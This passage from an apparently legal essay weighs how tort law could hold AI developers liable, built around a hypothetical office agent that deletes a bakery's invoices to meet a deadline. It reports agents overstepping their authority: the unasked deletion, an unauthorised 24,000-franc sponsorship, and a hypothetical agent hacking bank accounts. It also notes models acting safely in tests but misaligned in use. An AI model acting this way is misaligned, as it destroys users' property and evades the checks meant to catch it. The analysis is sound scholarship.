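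The developer could also have tested the agent by running it 1,000 times in a mock office where deleting files was the quickest way to finish. If the agent deleted files in one run out of 500 on average, this test would have had about an 86 percent chance of exposing the problem.

But somebody had to think of the test first, and the developer had a reason not to look for problems. Rane's paradox is that the companies best able to foresee harm from AI currently have the least incentive to do so. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If the developer had run the test and seen deleted files, it would have created evidence that it had actual knowledge of the risk.

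The duty to test removes this advantage in theory, because a court can treat the company as knowing what the test would have shown. In practice, the bakery's lawyers would have to persuade a jury that a competent developer would have thought to run the test. Rane would make this easier by having courts presume that companies should not use AI for decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut the presumption by publishing a full account of the model's behavior and letting outsiders test it on a realistic sample of its uses. This is sensible because it rewards a company for examining how its model behaves.

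The agent's log may contain evidence that the harm was foreseeable. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat a system's predictions as a stand-in for foresight when they trace responsibility back to people. Suppose the log includes the agent's note from 4:38 that the bakery might still need its invoices. That would be good evidence that the harm was predictable that afternoon, but weaker evidence that the developer's staff could have predicted it before release.

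### How widely to draw the class of harm

A company can be liable for a kind of harm it should have foreseen even if the particular accident was a surprise, as the Post Office was for the explosion at its manhole. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) applies this principle to AI and sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions and alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals different from the ones people gave it. The deleted invoices are arguably an alignment failure, since the agent prioritized the deadline over the client's records.

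Lior accepts that specific alignment failures are extremely hard to foresee. But experts warn about such failures in general, and companies sell the technology knowing the problem is inherent in it. She therefore wants courts to judge foreseeability at a high level of generality. Otherwise, she argues, companies could use the alignment problem to avoid liability altogether.

A class as wide as "alignment failure" risks covering almost anything an AI system does that nobody wanted. England's Court of Appeal rejected similar reasoning in the 2024 asbestos cases, refusing to call a risk foreseeable just because nobody had ruled it out. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* raises a related objection, that AI makes unusual and even unforeseeable errors which do not fit the traditional categories. It proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure.

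In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) agrees that general foreseeability can establish that a developer owed some duty of care. But Yao argues that it does not help a court divide the blame between the developer and the accounting firm that gave the agent permission to delete files.

A reasonable test of a class's width is whether a developer can use the class to decide what to check or prevent. "An agent might destroy data that gets in the way of its task" passes, because a developer can run the mock-office test and take the simple precaution of making the agent ask before it deletes anything. "An AI system might do something harmful" is too wide to suggest any particular check or precaution.

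Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, gives another reason for defining the class broadly. He argues that developers choose to make systems that are hard to understand and predict because they value accuracy and efficiency more, so it would be unfair to let them use that unpredictability as an excuse. He proposes that judges accept from the start that autonomous agents can foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. The facts of each case would still determine whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury.

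Abungu's argument is convincing about independence, since the developer chose to let its agent delete files without asking. It is less convincing about opacity, because nobody yet knows how to make a large model fully understandable without losing its abilities. His proposal also covers only personal injury, so it would not help the bakery.

### Risks that developers know about but cannot detect

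In the English hepatitis C case, the blood authorities had to pay damages for a risk they knew about, even though they could not tell which bags of blood were infected. AI developers are in a similar position, because they know a model will sometimes fail but not which jobs it will get wrong.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that if a model's fabrications, such as invented legal citations, can be calculated from its design and the text it receives, they are a foreseeable engineering risk and not an accident.

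But the blood authorities also lost because the judge thought the public was entitled to expect clean blood. Developers tell users that chatbots make mistakes, so a court might not call an invented citation a defect. The lawyer who files it is also responsible for checking it. A similar warning would protect the developer of the office agent less, because people who have read that an agent "can make mistakes" expect wrong figures, not missing invoices.

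### After the first warning

Several makers in the older cases got into the most trouble for how they responded to complaints. Suppose two other customers had told the agent's developer about missing files a month before the bakery lost its invoices. The developer could have sent every customer an update that made the agent ask before deleting files. A month's delay would therefore be harder to excuse than the same delay by a company that had to recall a machine.

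A developer could reply that it receives thousands of complaints a week and that two reports of missing files looked like user error. This reply is fair if the reports were vague, but not if the customers attached logs showing what the agent did.

The lesson also depends on the company finding out about the harm. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Because a software update can reach every customer at once, a severe failure could do most of its damage before anyone complains. In such cases, testing before release matters more than responding quickly afterward.

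### What is different about a trained model

**Trained models have no complete specification.** If a car leaves the factory with a bolt missing, a court can compare it with the manufacturer's drawings, but no document lists what a trained model should do in every situation. Ramakrishnan's account suggests a partial answer: developers publish general principles for their models' behavior, such as Anthropic's "constitution" and OpenAI's Model Spec, and use them in training. A court could hold a developer to its own document, although developers do not have perfect control over what a model learns.

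Courts can also rely on ordinary expectations, since people know without a specification that bookkeeping software should not destroy invoices. This is harder with advice. Ramakrishnan distinguishes a medical chatbot that makes up plainly false information from one that suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, a mistake a good doctor could also have made.

Developers can't test every use of a general-purpose model, because people use it for almost everything, whereas a developer of diagnostic software only has to think about diagnosis. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet and steal what is in it, and it would be odd to blame the developer because the model teaches well.

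But a developer can control dangerous actions without foreseeing every use. Yao recounts a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. A rule that the agent must ask before spending money would have prevented this, even if nobody at the developer had foreseen a request like his. Such rules work for deleting, paying and sending, but not for a chatbot that gives harmful advice, because all it does is write text.

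**A model may behave differently in tests than in use.** Some models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary conversations gave almost entirely safe answers to the usual test questions, but often gave misaligned ones when told to answer in a coding template. A developer could say that it tested carefully and the model passed. The best reply is that developers now know this can happen, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. De Havilland's chief structural engineer had a similar reason to distrust his fatigue test. A careful developer would vary the tests and monitor the model in use, though monitoring catches a problem only after customers have encountered it.

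**A few companies hold much of the knowledge.** Industry produced over 90 percent of notable frontier models in 2025, according to a Stanford report that Ramakrishnan quotes. Many independent testers used to work at the leading developers and depend on those companies for access to models. This makes it hard for an injured person to find an expert witness. Europe's test of accessible knowledge also works poorly when companies keep their research secret.

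European courts will be able to order companies to disclose documents, and researchers publish many failures, including those found in the emergent misalignment experiments. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further and make a developer pay extra damages if it injures someone and did not try to discover and disclose the harm.

**Developers can change a model after release.** Grünenthal could withdraw thalidomide but could not alter the tablets people had already taken. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it and correct the model overnight, so it has a weaker excuse for unforeseen harms. It does not have this control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Ramakrishnan doubts that the original developer should always pay when somebody else has badly modified its model. Constant monitoring means reading customers'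 private files, and a hurried correction can cause new problems.

**Technology often causes harm through somebody's choices.** *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, can usually assign responsibility if either the user controls what the system does or the developer can foresee how it will behave. AI agents weaken both the user's control and the developer's foresight. When the accounting firm's agent deleted the invoices, the firm had not chosen the deletion and the developer had not known it would happen.

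Van der Merwe and colleagues note that, under the modern approach, a third person's misuse of a product usually protects the maker only if it was unforeseeable. Rane describes a recent case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot system, in which Tesla argued that the driver should have prevented the crash and the jury was not convinced. Yao reports that California has also passed a law, AB 316, that prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defense. None of this settles how much each party should pay.

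Nobody warned the first CFC manufacturers about damage to the ozone layer, but researchers warned for years that AI systems might pursue a goal in harmful ways. Lior mentions a famous thought experiment in which an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up the whole earth.

Developers can fairly reply that an engineer cannot learn what to fix from a story about paperclips, and that companies cannot act on every prediction of disaster. Other warnings were more concrete. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described an agent that is told to make money and hacks into bank accounts to do it. They thought this was at least arguably foreseeable. An agent that deletes invoices to meet a deadline is a much milder example of the same problem.

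### Does existing law suffice?

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that existing law already has enough ways to handle AI. When a plaintiff cannot identify the exact fault, a court can sometimes infer carelessness if the accident would not normally happen without it. In litigation over Toyota cars that suddenly accelerated, a federal court let the claims proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify a specific software bug. Dickinson adds that someone who cannot prove a wrong should not necessarily be able to recover anything, and that private insurance is a better way to cover such losses. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) similarly concludes from an economic analysis that AI largely fits traditional liability rules.

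The bakery could lose its case even if the harm was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan explains that American negligence law generally does not require people to avoid causing purely financial loss to strangers. The bakery can sue the developer for negligence if a court treats the invoices as damaged property. If the court instead treats the $40,000 bill as a purely financial loss, the bakery will probably lose, however careless the developer was. Lior's approach would not change this, because it only makes the harm easier to call foreseeable.

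### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability but would change negligence law in two ways. He would require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional wrongs or crimes if a person did them, even when the loss is purely financial. He would also let a plaintiff whose injury came from a clear malfunction put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A malfunction could mean behavior that would be seriously unlawful in a human or that violates a clear expectation of safety.

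A bookkeeper who secretly destroyed a client's invoices to meet a deadline would probably be committing a serious wrong, so the bakery's case against the developer should reach a jury. The bakery would not need to find an expert who understands the model and has no ties to the industry. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful.

The doctrine's main weakness is that lawyers will argue about what counts as a clear malfunction. The developer would point out that the accounting firm had given the agent permission to delete files. The doctrine also does little to divide the blame between the developer and the firm. Yao's approach is more useful for that, because he would use the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorized. The employee had authorized the filing, but the agent never asked about the deletion, so most of the responsibility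 should fall on the developer. If the employee had approved a plan that included deleting the invoices, more of it should fall on the firm.

### Diamantis's comparison with humans and other AI

*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes treating an AI system as negligent if it causes injury more often than the average for everyone doing the same kind of work, human and AI combined. This test would not require anyone to explain why the system acted as it did, for example why an agent deleted invoices.

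Suppose that human bookkeepers wrongly destroy records in 50 of every million jobs, and this agent does so in 30. When humans do 90 percent of the work and the agent does the rest, the average rate is 48 per million. The agent is better than average, so the bakery gets nothing. A few years later, humans and the agent each do 20 percent of the work, and newer agents with a rate of 10 per million do the other 60 percent. The average has fallen to 22, so the same agent is now worse than average and counts as negligent.

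The standard encourages developers to keep improving, and it would be easy to apply if everyone agreed on the numbers. But somebody has to decide what counts as the same kind of work, and Ramakrishnan doubts that there is a principled way to do this for general-purpose models. The agent might look excellent if the comparison were "all office tasks" and terrible if it were "filing accounts that the program has rejected". He also points out that comparing a medical model with human doctors becomes circular once most doctors use that model.

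A system can also be safer than humans on average and still fail in a way that would have been easy to prevent. The agent in the early example is safer than human bookkeepers, but a request for confirmation would have saved the invoices and taken almost no effort. Its absence would count against the developer under Learned Hand's formula but not under Diamantis's standard.

### Porcaro's case for strict liability

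Porcaro would treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with dynamite, which can do serious damage even when everyone is careful. The company would then pay for the harm even if it had been careful, and jurors would not have to interpret the latest research. The company hosting the model and the user might each be liable for the full amount.

Porcaro's argument works best for models that can break into computer systems, since developers admit that their safeguards are imperfect. An office agent is much harder to compare to dynamite. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally used this rule for risks of physical harm, not for stolen data or financial loss. If a court did extend it to the bakery's invoices, the developer would have to pay, and the small accounting firm might have to as well.

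Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, although they receive only part of the benefit. They might respond by making models less useful, for example by having them refuse questions about safe doses of a common medicine. He also notes that no liability rule can make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupts it. He therefore wants regulators to require precautions.

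### The European defense

Under Europe's new product liability directive, the bakery could not claim, because the directive does not compensate businesses or cover data that people use for work. Suppose instead that the client was a retired teacher and the agent deleted her household records. She could claim the cost of recovering them, although the developer might argue that the accounting firm was using the records for work.

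If the teacher showed that the agent was defective and had caused the loss, the developer could try the development-risk defense for undiscoverable defects. Neither the developer's surprise nor other developers' failure to test for deleted files would matter. The defense would probably fail, because researchers had already described agents that pursue a goal by harmful means, and testing the agent in a mock office would have revealed the problem. The developer's position would be worse if the first complaints had arrived before the teacher lost her records, because it could have sent an update.

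| Rule | Would the client win against the developer? | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| Existing American negligence law | Possibly | Whether lost records count as property damage, and proof of carelessness |
| Lior's broad foreseeability | Somewhat more likely | The same, but the developer could not rely on surprise |
| Ramakrishnan's new duty and malfunction doctrine | Probably reaches a jury | Whether the deletion was a clear malfunction |
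| Diamantis's standard | No at first, yes later | How often humans and other AI systems destroy records |
| Porcaro's strict liability | Yes, if it applies | Whether courts extend the rule to lost data |
| European directive | No for the bakery, probably yes for the teacher | Who lost the data and what they used it for |

In practice, the bakery would probably claim against the accounting firm first, because it has a contract with the firm and none with the developer. The firm would then have to recover the money from the developer under their subscription agreement, which may limit what the developer owes.
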